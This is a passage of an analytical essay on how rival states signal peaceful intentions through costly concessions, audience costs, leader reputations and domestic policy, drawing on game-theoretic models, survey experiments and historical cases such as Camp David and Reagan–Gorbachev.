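Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, hold that no state can be confident of another's intentions. They argue that without a world government, each state has to plan as if its rivals were hostile. They expect cooperation to be temporary and never based on real trust.

Offensive realists object that costly signals face a "Goldilocks problem": a concession large enough to convince a rival is too dangerous for a peaceful state to make, while a safer one is easy for a hostile state to copy. They conclude that the conditions for a believable signal rarely, if ever, occur.

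In Kydd's model, these two problems arise when the stakes are too high or too low. The objection would hold only if there were no level of stakes in between. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state cannot simply assume the worst, because a state that ignores an informative concession miscalculates its interests. A state that always assumes hostility also loses the cooperation it could have had with peaceful rivals.

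The reply works well against the claim that reassurance is impossible in principle, but the objection is stronger as a practical warning. A range of 0.37 to 0.40 leaves very little room for error, and no government can measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal that precisely. If expansionist states gain enough from deception, the range can be empty even for perfectly rational states. It also changes with the rival's ambitions. At a prior trust of 0.3, a step of 0.6 would deter an expansionist state that values exploitation at 1.5, but a state that values it at 2 would be deterred only by a step of at least about 0.65.

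Rivals vary in how ambitious they are. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson 2022) analyzes a related problem with a range of possible partners. In each period of the game, one party chooses the size of a project and the other either cooperates or betrays the first. The gains and losses grow with the project, and only the second party knows how much it would gain from betrayal. Governments can likewise split an agreement into several steps, so that they need not stake everything on a single guess about the rival's ambitions.

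States can also widen the range by making cheating less damaging. In the original example, no first step works when prior trust is 0.15. If inspectors gave enough warning, or border fortifications enough protection, to cut the loss from 0.9 to 0.5 for both sides, any step between about 0.45 and 0.58 would separate the two types. Security-seeking states could then risk a larger first step, and expansionist states would still find it too large to imitate. Alternatively, states can begin with a policy whose value depends little on what the rival does, a property known in the theory as payoff independence.

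### The model in the laboratory

To test whether people reason as the model assumes, Yoder and Haynes paid 321 volunteers, almost all of them undergraduates, to play the two-round game at Purdue University. Each of the 18 sessions repeated the game between 24 and 43 times, and together they produced 8,046 observations.

A computer paired the players at random in each game and gave each one either peaceful or hostile incentives. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 for mutual cooperation and $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator. For a hostile player, these two amounts were reversed. A player who cooperated with a defector earned nothing, and two defectors earned $0.33 each. The players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second.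 Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were.

Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favor cooperation. The model predicted that peaceful players would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that in 14, every pair of peaceful players would go on to cooperate in the second. A theory that failed under these conditions would be unlikely to do better among governments.

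As the stakes rose, both types cooperated less in the first round, but hostile players' cooperation fell off at lower stakes, as the model predicts. Peaceful players accounted for less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at stakes of 0.2, but nearly 85 percent at stakes of 2. The players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes than at low ones. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

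Averaged over the three levels of trust, second-round cooperation between peaceful players peaked at just over 40 percent, when the first-round stakes were 0.6. With high trust, it peaked at 54 percent. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although according to the model, cooperation should have been a fully reliable signal at 0.8 and 1.

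Low trust therefore did more harm than Kydd's optimistic statement implies. Yoder and Haynes do not treat this as a refutation of the model, because the range of suitable stakes in the model narrows as trust falls. Players who respond a little differently from the model's rational states will miss a narrow range more often than a wide one.

Excessive caution accounts for part of the shortfall. Even when cooperation was the better choice given how the other players actually behaved, peaceful players defected in the first round 43.4 percent of the time. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a peaceful player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting.

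Some of these players may have disliked risk, but their guesses suggest that they were also too pessimistic about their partners. In conditions where a signal should have separated the types, peaceful players who had defected raised their trust by about 19 percentage points after seeing a partner cooperate, compared with about 25 points for those who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time and the cooperators 79 percent, a gap that a general dislike of risk would not explain. Confusion about the rules is also an unlikely explanation, because players did not behave noticeably differently as a session went on.

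Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave. All participants in the laboratory experiment faced the same rules, but only some assumed the worst. If governments differ in the same way, the cause is more likely to be leaders' psychology or domestic institutions than the absence of a world government.

Officials may reason better than students, in which case the experiment exaggerates the shortfall. But the students knew the exact payoffs and chance that their partner was peaceful, which officials do not. The experiment also left out the hardest cases. Trust never started below one third, and the best outcome paid $1 to both types, so hostile players never had more to gain from deception than peaceful players had from cooperation.

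A sender that expects a pessimistic rival may have reason to make its first concession larger, since the players found cooperation at high stakes more convincing. But peaceful players became much less willing to cooperate when the first-round stakes rose from 1 to 2.

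## Choosing the kind of cost a democracy or an autocracy can show

Two concessions that cost a state the same amount can give its rival very different reasons for trust, depending on when and under what conditions the state pays. A government can spend the money today or commit to spending it over the next ten years. It can lose the money whatever happens, or only if it breaks its word. Its political system affects which of these costs it can accept and which ones a foreign government can see.

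### Quek's four kinds of cost

Research on signaling long relied on two kinds of cost, which the political scientist James Fearon defined in 1997. A leader can tie his hands, so that going back on his word will hurt him later, or he can sink costs by spending something up front that he can't recover. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two kinds differ in two ways at once: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating these two features gives four kinds of cost.

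| | The sender pays whatever it does | The bill depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| The sender pays later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

Quek developed the scheme for threats, but each kind has a counterpart in reassurance.

Tying hands imposes a cost only if the sender breaks its word. In a public letter of October 27, 1962, President Kennedy offered assurances that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under inspection. A president with no plan to invade gave up very little, but one who invaded anyway would have broken his word in front of voters, allies and Latin American governments.

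A sender cannot recover a sunk cost, whatever it does later. In December 1999, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for damage to its embassy in Belgrade, which American aircraft had bombed in May. Nothing the United States did afterward could recover the money, and the payment did not make another strike harder or easier.

Installment costs fall due in the future. For example, Egypt and Israel have paid part of the yearly bill for the observers who have monitored their peace in the Sinai since 1982. A government can stop paying such bills, so Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it could later refuse to pay. An installment may be inescapable because, for example, dismantling a base would cost more than running it. If the sender could refuse, it may need to add a penalty for nonpayment, which means tying its hands as well.

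The sender incurs a reducible cost at once and recovers some or all of it by behaving as promised. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest escrow in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where a state hands over assets that it gets back only if it honors its commitment. A gas pipeline to a rival works similarly, because the builder earns back the cost only while the rival keeps buying gas.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. A state that scraps its missiles wastes the money it spent on them and also makes it harder for itself to attack. A nervous neighbor probably cares more about the second effect.

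### Which costs deter a deceiver

An invented example shows why the kind of cost matters. Suppose a security-seeking state gains 100 from its neighbor's trust, through trade and lower defense spending. An expansionist state gains 60 from the same trust if it keeps the peace, but 150 if it uses that trust to launch a surprise attack.

A rival cannot use a sunk cost to tell these two states apart. At a cost of 80, the security-seeking state still comes out 20 ahead, and the expansionist state, which plans to attack, comes out 70 ahead. At a cost of 120, only the expansionist state would accept it. An installment cost has the same weakness, and it deters the attacker even less if it can stop the installments once the war begins.

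With a penalty of 100 for attacking, the expansionist state now gets 50 from an attack and 60 from peace, so it keeps the peace, while the security-seeking state incurs no penalty. A deposit of 100 that the sender forfeits by attacking has the same effect. Both types would accept either arrangement, so the neighbor does not learn which type it faces, but it is safe with both as long as the penalty or deposit exceeds 90. In practice, someone has to impose a penalty after the breach and may decline to do it, whereas the sender has already handed over a deposit.

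Sunk costs are more informative when the expansionist state is less ambitious. If the surprise attack were worth only 70, a sunk cost of 80 would leave the expansionist state worse off and the security-seeking state better off, so only the security-seeking state would incur it. As in Kydd's model, the result depends on how much a deceiver gains from being trusted compared with an honest state.

Russia's Nord Stream 2 pipeline to Germany shows how a reducible cost can fail as a signal of peaceful intentions. The pipeline was finished in September 2021 at a cost of about $11 billion, which it could earn back only by carrying gas. Germany suspended its approval on February 22, 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two days later. European companies had financed about half of the project, so Russia had less at stake than the total suggests. The route also bypassed Ukraine,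 which would have made it easier for Russia to keep selling gas while fighting there. To judge whether the pipeline was evidence of peaceful intentions, a German official would have needed to know how much Vladimir Putin wanted control of Ukraine. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, but they have the same worry about AI, where no deposit may be large enough to outweigh the gains from dominance.

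### Quek's experiments

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then rated how likely Country X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

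| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs made the threat significantly more believable than no cost did. For installment costs, the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), although the difference between low and high cost was marginally significant. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

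When costs were low, only reducible costs helped. A low cost of any of the other three kinds was no more convincing than none, perhaps because a sender who could have paid 10 and chose to pay 2 looks half-hearted. If governments react the same way, a payment of $28 million by a country as rich as the United States offers little reassurance.

The advantage of reducible costs is less clear than the table suggests. A costless threat is the same whichever kind of cost the question mentions, yet the scores for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording seems to have changed the answers more than a high cost did for three of the four kinds of cost. At high cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same.

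Ordinary Americans judging an imaginary dispute may also differ from officials judging a real one. Encouragingly, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found that both tied hands and sunk costs shaped how members of Israel's parliament assessed a country's resolve. But this experiment, like Quek's, dealt with resolve rather than promises of restraint.

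### The case for a democratic advantage

Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies are better at tying their hands. When a leader backs down from a public threat, people at home may punish him for it, a penalty known as audience costs. This gives a bluffing leader more reason to stay quiet, so a rival can take a public threat more seriously. Fearon expected audience costs to be larger in democracies because voters can remove a leader at the next election, while a dictator's subjects may have to risk their lives to remove him. He thought clearer signals would also ease the security dilemma between democracies. Between a democracy and an autocracy, the same logic would give the autocracy more reason to believe the democracy than the democracy has to believe the autocracy.

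Voters can punish leaders only for what they find out about. Using 35 years of data on military disputes, Potter and Baum found that democratic threats are credible only where the media reach most people and the opposition is strong enough to expose a leader's failures. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates audience costs for each country instead of assuming they are higher in democracies, also links them to a free press. V-Dem recorded declines in freedom of expression and in constraints on the president in the United States, which would therefore make American pledges somewhat less binding.

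### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replied that audience costs can arise without elections. They require people at home who can join forces to punish a leader, who think backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and whose power over the leader is visible from abroad. In many autocracies, senior officials fit this description.

Officials who want to remove an autocrat have to coordinate, because one who acts alone may go to prison. They can safely find out whether others will join them only if the ruler does not control the secret police. Each also has to expect to keep his own job afterward. The men who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 met both conditions, since the KGB was on their side and nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts after he fell. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung, by contrast, filled high offices with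 relatives and loyalists, who would have fallen with them.

Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She measured how often targets of a threat or use of force responded militarily, on the assumption that targets resist less when they believe the challenger. After controlling for the balance of power, geography and other factors, she estimated the chance of resistance at about 27 percent for democracies, one-party regimes and monarchies in which the royal family rules collectively. It was 37 percent for military regimes, 44 percent for new democracies and 48 percent for personal dictatorships. On these figures, established democracies have no advantage over one-party states. A pledge from Beijing should therefore be more credible if outsiders think that Xi's colleagues could still remove him.

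### Nationalist protest in China

Outsiders can rarely observe debates inside a politburo, but they can observe street protests. In work published in 2013 and 2014, Jessica Chen Weiss argued that Chinese leaders signal their intentions by allowing or stopping protests against foreign countries. Such protests are dangerous for the government because people who gather to denounce Japan or the United States may go on to denounce their own leaders for weakness. Letting a protest grow ties the government's hands by making it harder to concede later. Stopping one early reassures the other country, because the government accepts nationalists' anger as a sunk cost to keep relations calm.

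Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. After the Belgrade bombing in May 1999, Chinese authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and pelt it with stones. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane, the authorities prevented demonstrations. She found that China's handling of protest influenced what American officials believed about its resolve. The second case was only partly reassurance, because China also held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

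Both signals are easy to misread. Foreign officials may dismiss a protest as staged, especially if universities provide the buses, as some did in 1999. When the police prevent a march, foreigners see nothing, so they have to know that many people wanted to join it. Preventing protests also becomes a weaker signal as the police get better at it. If they can quietly stop any protest, the leadership risks little by having them do so, and an expansionist government would do it too.

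Chinese leaders can also soften the public's reaction. In survey experiments that Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Chinese respondents disapproved of inaction more when it followed an explicit threat, much as audience cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government said that success would come later.

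### Doubts about the record

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined the two datasets that researchers had most often used to show that democratic threats work better. The datasets contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind, because many of the clashes they cover involved no demand. They also do not properly measure whether a threat worked, since a target may decide against a military response and still refuse the challenger's demand. When Downes and Sechser used data limited to explicit demands backed by force, democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

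This criticism also weakens Weeks's case for autocracies, because she measured success by the lack of a military response. Her figures may reflect which governments provoke resistance rather than which ones rivals believe. Her argument about how officials punish rulers does not depend on the figures, but it has less statistical support than it first appears.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid clear commitments to keep room to maneuver, and that the public cares more about a policy's result than about whether it matches what the leader said. They also argue that authoritarian targets do not see democratic politics the way the theory requires. If so, Fearon's mechanism is weakest between democracies and autocracies, where governments most need it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg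 studied a dozen great-power crises and also found little sign that audience costs mattered.

A defender of the theory can answer that leaders who fear punishment avoid the situations that would bring it, so historians should expect to find few who were punished. This is a fair reply to critics who only count punished leaders, but it does not help much if leaders rarely make binding statements. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) describes an experiment on whether targets notice these costs. The 1,404 American participants correctly perceived that the leader of a challenging state would face costs at home, but they were citizens of a democracy, and the doubt is whether officials in autocracies notice.

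### Promises to an enemy

Nearly all of this evidence concerns threats, and a promise of restraint works differently in domestic politics. Many voters may be glad when a leader breaks such a promise, because doing so takes something from the enemy, whereas backing down from a threat concedes something. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain.

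Senator Barry Goldwater attacked Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, complaining that it had locked communism into Latin America. Voters who agreed with Goldwater would hardly have punished Kennedy for invading, and the risk of war with the Soviet Union probably restrained him far more than they did.

Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the public punishes leaders who break a promise to stay out of a conflict. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that people who value consistency should object to such a broken promise as well as to an empty threat, and their American respondents did disapprove of a president who broke the promise. Quek got a similar result in 2017. But when Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs*, repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in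 the summer of 2021, the leader who entered the war after promising to stay out lost no support, although the leader who abandoned a threat still lost support.

A president may also be able to avoid the penalty by justifying his decision. *Is There a Trump Effect* found that, during the 2016 presidential transition, Americans were more forgiving of a president who backed down from a threat if he said doing so was in America's interest. That excuse should be at least as easy to use for a broken promise to a rival, since a president can always point to something alarming the rival has done.

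Promises are also harder to enforce than threats because of how long they may have to last. A rival can test a threat within days by refusing to comply, while the leader who made it is still in office. A promise not to exploit an advantage may have to hold for decades, after that leader has retired and the public can no longer punish them for breaking it. Breaking a promise is also easier to disguise than backing down from a threat, because a government can describe almost any new weapon as defensive.

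Foreign opinion is another possible source of punishment. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults in May 2024 to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could count as violating the country's earlier commitment to peace. All respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

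News of the broken commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 points, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the five-point drop in the share who would believe it was not statistically significant. So Americans punished a rival more than an ally for the same conduct. Takei also asked about support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of those eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not lose more than Japan in any of them.

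This kind of penalty harms a state's reputation abroad, so an autocracy can incur it even if its leaders have no voters or rival officials to fear. The experiment does not establish that the prospect of this penalty makes China's promises more believable. It would do so only if Beijing cared about being believed later and other governments knew that it cared. The respondents also did not become clearly less willing to work with Beijing, so a government could lose credibility and still keep much of the cooperation it wanted.

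### What each regime can use

Sunk, installment and reducible costs don't depend on a public that can punish a broken promise, so an autocrat can use them too. He can often act faster than a president who needs votes in Congress. But a rival learns from a cost only if it matters to the people who make the decision, and a dictator may not feel the loss of state money. In a democracy, outsiders can see from budgets and debates what a concession costs and who objects to it, but the next government can often reverse the concession.

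| Cost | Regime | What the sender can do | What a foreign receiver can see | How the signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Democracy | Ratify a treaty or pass a law that limits its forces | Debates, votes, court rulings and news reports | Voters approve of the breach, or a new government withdraws |
| Tying hands | Autocracy | Have the ruling party publicly endorse a pledge | Whether officials have removed leaders before, but little of what they think now | The ruler controls the police and promotions, so nobody dares to punish him |
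| Sunk | Democracy | Pay compensation, or cancel a weapon after paying for it | Budgets and closed production lines | The cost is too small, or the weapon had already failed |
| Sunk | Autocracy | Destroy weapons by decree, or stop a nationalist protest | Destruction if foreign witnesses attend, and protest bans if people plainly wanted to march | The ruler does not feel the loss, or expects to gain more from deception |
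| Installment | Democracy | Fund observers for many years | The yearly vote on the money | A later legislature cuts the funds |
| Installment | Autocracy | Sign a long-term agreement to pay a foreign body | Payments that arrive on time | The ruler stops paying, and nobody at home can object |
| Reducible | Democracy | Place assets in escrow with the legislature's consent | The size of the deposit and the terms for its return | A breach is worth more than the deposit, or the holder gives the assets back too early |
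| Reducible | Autocracy | Place assets abroad, or build a pipeline that pays only in peacetime | The asset, and often who financed it | State companies or foreign investors bear the loss, or the ruler wants territory more than money |

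## Choosing the leader who makes the offer

A concession that one leader can make easily can ruin another. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, so few Americans suspected him of softness when he visited Beijing in 1972. A president with a more conciliatory reputation would have faced much stronger opposition. Political scientists call leaders who favor threats and confrontation "hawks" and those who favor cooperation and compromise "doves." Whether a hawk or a dove makes the better peacemaker depends partly on who at home can punish a leader for trying to make peace.

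### Why voters trust a hawk's offer

Voters do not see intelligence reports, so they judge a peace offer partly by who makes it. A dove may offer peace because conditions favor it, or only because doves like compromise. Hawks dislike compromise, so voters infer that a hawk who offers peace has a good reason.

Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that conditions favor a deal with a rival. They expect a dovish president to propose one whenever conditions are favorable, and 70 percent of the time when they are not. They expect a hawk to propose one half the time when conditions are favorable and 5 percent of the time when they are not. Bayes' rule gives the voters' estimate after each president's proposal:

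- Dove: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.49) = 38 percent
- Hawk: 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035) = 81 percent

If voters support a deal only when they think conditions probably favor it, they will reject the dove's proposal even when he is right. They will accept the hawk's, but he misses half of the good opportunities.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested for this advantage in a series of survey experiments. In one, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) described for general readers, 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027, randomly presented as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, especially in the Arctic. Half of the respondents read that the president had removed troops from the region and canceled exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing.

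The withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents were more confident that the policy served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

The hawk still lost support by making the gesture. He gained support only when respondents learned that China had responded with friendship, while the dove lost support even then. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. A hawk therefore risks less than a dove, but he still needs the rival to reciprocate.

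### How elections change the answer

Most of this research concerns leaders who face elections, although most major rivalries include at least one leader who does not. Michael Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that hawks have the advantage in making peace in democracies, because leaders there have to convince voters. An autocrat can make peace without convincing voters, so it matters more whether he wants peace, which favors doves.

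For the earlier example, the table gives the share of favorable opportunities on which each leader would propose a deal and get it accepted at home, assuming officials judge conditions correctly and want a deal whenever conditions favor one.

| Who can block the deal | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, who cannot judge conditions for themselves | 0% | 50% |
| Senior officials, who can | 100% | 50% |
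| Nobody | 100% | 50% |

The middle row reflects Goldfien's argument that senior officials don't respond to a hawk's reputation as voters do, even in some autocracies where, as Weeks showed, they can remove the ruler. That reputation helps a hawk with voters only because they know less than he does. Officials with long experience of foreign affairs can judge a deal for themselves, and the ruler may even depend on them for information. They may block a bad deal, but they have no special reason to trust a hawk's judgment over a dove's.

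This is persuasive where officials are well informed and care mainly about the national interest, but neither condition is certain to hold. Most of Brezhnev's civilian colleagues, for instance, knew too little about the army's posture to judge an arms agreement well. Officials may also oppose peace because it threatens their budgets or careers, and a hawk whom the generals regard as one of their own might overcome that resistance more easily than a dove.

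Regime type also affects whom a rival wants to negotiate with. A rival wants a partner who means what he offers and can deliver it. In a democracy, delivering is often the harder part, so a rival has reason to prefer a hawk. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about. A rival worries less about whether an autocrat can deliver, so it prefers an autocrat who plainly wants peace.

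But a hawk's offer surprises the rival as well as the voters, and the rival may suspect a trick. Goldfien cites research suggesting that foreign governments and publics find doves more attractive partners for reasons like this. A hawkish reputation can help convince a rival that an agreement would survive at home, but the hawk still has to give other evidence that he wants peace.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

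Ronald Reagan opposed détente, the easing of tension with Moscow in the 1970s, and called it a "one-way street" at his first press conference as president. His predecessor, Jimmy Carter, took office hoping to cooperate with the Soviet Union but came to worry that negotiations made him look soft on communism. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he pursued cooperation, while approval of Reagan's surged when he began to negotiate in earnest. The contrast fits the theory, but Reagan was by then dealing with Mikhail Gorbachev, and voters may have been responding as much to a friendlier Soviet leader as to Reagan's toughness.

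Gorbachev did not have to worry about elections. He replaced Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, with Eduard Shevardnadze and surrounded himself with officials who favored cooperation. Dovish presidents, by contrast, often appoint hawks to reassure the public. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Gorbachev saw no need to explain the full direction of his foreign policy to the Soviet people. This freedom helped him show flexibility on nuclear inspections and make the arms cuts that later reassured the West.

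Reagan and Gorbachev each saw the other's value. In July 1986, Nixon urged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president, and Gorbachev needed little persuading. After Reagan died in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". This tribute is weaker evidence than Nixon's 1986 advice because it was written much later and people rarely speak ill of a dead partner.

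Gorbachev's proposals were hard for the American side to refuse. When he wrote to suggest nuclear reductions, some officials wanted to dismiss the letter as a publicity stunt. Reagan preferred to accept its goals and negotiate the details, because he thought it would soon become clear if the letter was a stunt. By late 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favorably as unfavorably, which made it easier for Reagan to win support for the agreement at home. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan feared Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev from keeping his side of the agreement.

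### Begin and Sadat

Menachem Begin, who became prime minister of Israel in 1977, had once led the Irgun, an underground paramilitary group. A CIA analysis that year described his views as hard-line. His peace plan would return to Egypt most of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted such concessions, there could be no alternative. Shortly before parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 percent of Israelis supported them.

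Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, could take larger political risks. In November 1977 he flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. Security forces forcefully broke up student protests against the trip. When foreign ministers resigned over his policy, Sadat carried on as his own foreign minister. William Quandt, one of the American negotiators at Camp David, thought Sadat seemed unworried about public opinion.

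Sadat complained in 1975 that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public. He found Begin exasperating to negotiate with, but believed that Begin could persuade Israelis to give up land for peace. Begin's government valued Sadat because he would make a separate agreement that put less weight on Palestinian national aspirations, an issue on which Begin would not yield. The resulting 1979 treaty returned the Sinai to Egypt, demilitarized it and opened the Suez Canal to Israeli ships.

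Sadat's earlier record shows that a dovish autocrat can still fail to get a response. Within months of taking office in 1970, he surprised American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord with Israel that would reopen the Suez Canal. No agreement followed, and in October 1973 he launched a surprise attack on Israeli forces. Sending an army across the canal may also have protected him from looking weak when he later sought peace. If so, he had some of the credibility that, according to the theory, only hawks have.

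### What two successes can show

Goldfien chose two rivalries that had little in common except that each paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. Egypt and Israel shared a border and disputed a large territory, while the United States and the Soviet Union did neither. Soviet power was declining relative to American power, whereas Egypt had been closing the gap with Israel. Senior officials could constrain Gorbachev, but Sadat ruled personally. Both rivalries eased, so none of the conditions that differed between them can have been necessary for that outcome.

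This design cannot rule out causes that the two cases share. For example, both autocrats led countries under severe economic strain and had a strong motive to spend less on their rivalry. In January 1977, riots over food prices forced Sadat to restore subsidies he had just cut, which also suggests that he had to heed the Egyptian public on some matters. Because Goldfien studied only successes, his cases cannot show how often a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove fail to make peace, or how often other pairs succeed.

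Nixon's trip to China gave the hawk's advantage its popular name, but it is also a counterexample to the half of the theory about authoritarian leaders. Mao had fought American troops in Korea and shelled islands held by Taiwan, so it is hard to call him a dove. He improved relations with Washington because he feared Moscow more. West Germany's Willy Brandt is a counterexample on the democratic side. He was a dove, and he signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970. His opponents came within two votes of removing him in April 1972, but he won the election that November.

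Goldfien claims only that some pairings make peace more likely, so neither case refutes him. But the cases do suggest that a common enemy can make up for an autocrat's hawkishness, and that a democratic dove can succeed if he accepts a serious risk of losing office. A government would be unwise to reject a suitable offer just because the wrong sort of leader made it.

### When the next leader takes over

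Even an ideal pair of leaders can make promises that their successors will not keep. In 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, Senator Tom Cotton told Iranian leaders in an open letter that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. The administration concluded the agreement without Republican support, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

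In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her book, Rachel Myrick (2026) uses this case to show how polarization undermines a democracy's promises. Disagreement at home can normally help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress will reject a weak deal. But if the opposition gains by wrecking any deal, foreign governments have less reason to make concessions. Presidents who cannot get the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires turn to executive agreements and nonbinding commitments, which their successors can abandon more easily.

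The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles shows the value of broad support. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

Polarization may also reduce the hawk's advantage. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge how a president had handled imaginary crises with an adversary. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy if their own party's president had chosen it and to disapprove of the same policy if the other party's president had. If voters judge a peace offer in the same way, a hawk's reputation will do less to win over the other party's voters, although his own party may still follow him.

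Foreigners notice these divisions. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States. Respondents read about an imaginary 2028 American government whose features varied at random, then said how they felt about it and whether they could rely on its promise to protect their country against nuclear threats. For Americans, the second question was about US promises to allies.

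| Feature of American politics | Change in favorable views (points) | Change in belief in nuclear protection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic rather than Republican president | No significant change | No significant change |

Electing a president from the other party would therefore do little by itself to restore confidence. A smaller survey in Britain and the United States in June 2025, after Trump returned to office, produced broadly similar results.

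The effects on belief in American protection were much smaller than those on general opinion, and all the foreign respondents came from friendly countries. Webley-Brown and Sukin call for tests among American adversaries. A rival might draw the opposite conclusion about divided government. Allies want Washington to act quickly in their defense, whereas Beijing could be reassured if Congress could stop a president from attacking. Beijing would still have to worry about whether the next president would honor an agreement.

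Autocracies avoid scheduled changes of leader, but their promises can depend heavily on one person. An autocrat who can make a bold offer without consulting voters can usually withdraw it the same way, and he may also lose power. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power from Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but if it had succeeded, Western governments would have faced leaders with very different aims.

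Egypt's promise survived a harsher test when Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in October 1981, before Israel had completed its withdrawal from the Sinai. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty, as did the governments that followed Mubarak's fall in 2011. They had good reason to, because a new war would have put at risk the territory Egypt had recovered and the large amounts of American aid it received.

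## Using domestic policy to show foreign intentions

A government that fears its rival may not dare to cut its army to prove it is peaceful. It can still free political prisoners or loosen censorship, which the rival can do little to exploit. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (*American Political Science Review*, 2026), Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus argue that such choices can begin to build trust between rivals who are too suspicious to start with arms control.

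### Payoff independence

An arms cut is risky because its value depends on whether the rival disarms too, while a welfare reform has much the same effect on the government that makes it whatever the rival does.

Payoff independence measures this difference on a scale from 0, where the result of a choice depends entirely on what the rival does, to 1, where it does not depend on the rival at all. Changes to welfare or land use are usually close to 1, and arms cuts are close to 0. Press freedom falls in between, because a rival could spread propaganda through newly free newspapers. A ruler can still lose a great deal from a highly independent choice. If he frees his critics, for example, he may lose power to them.

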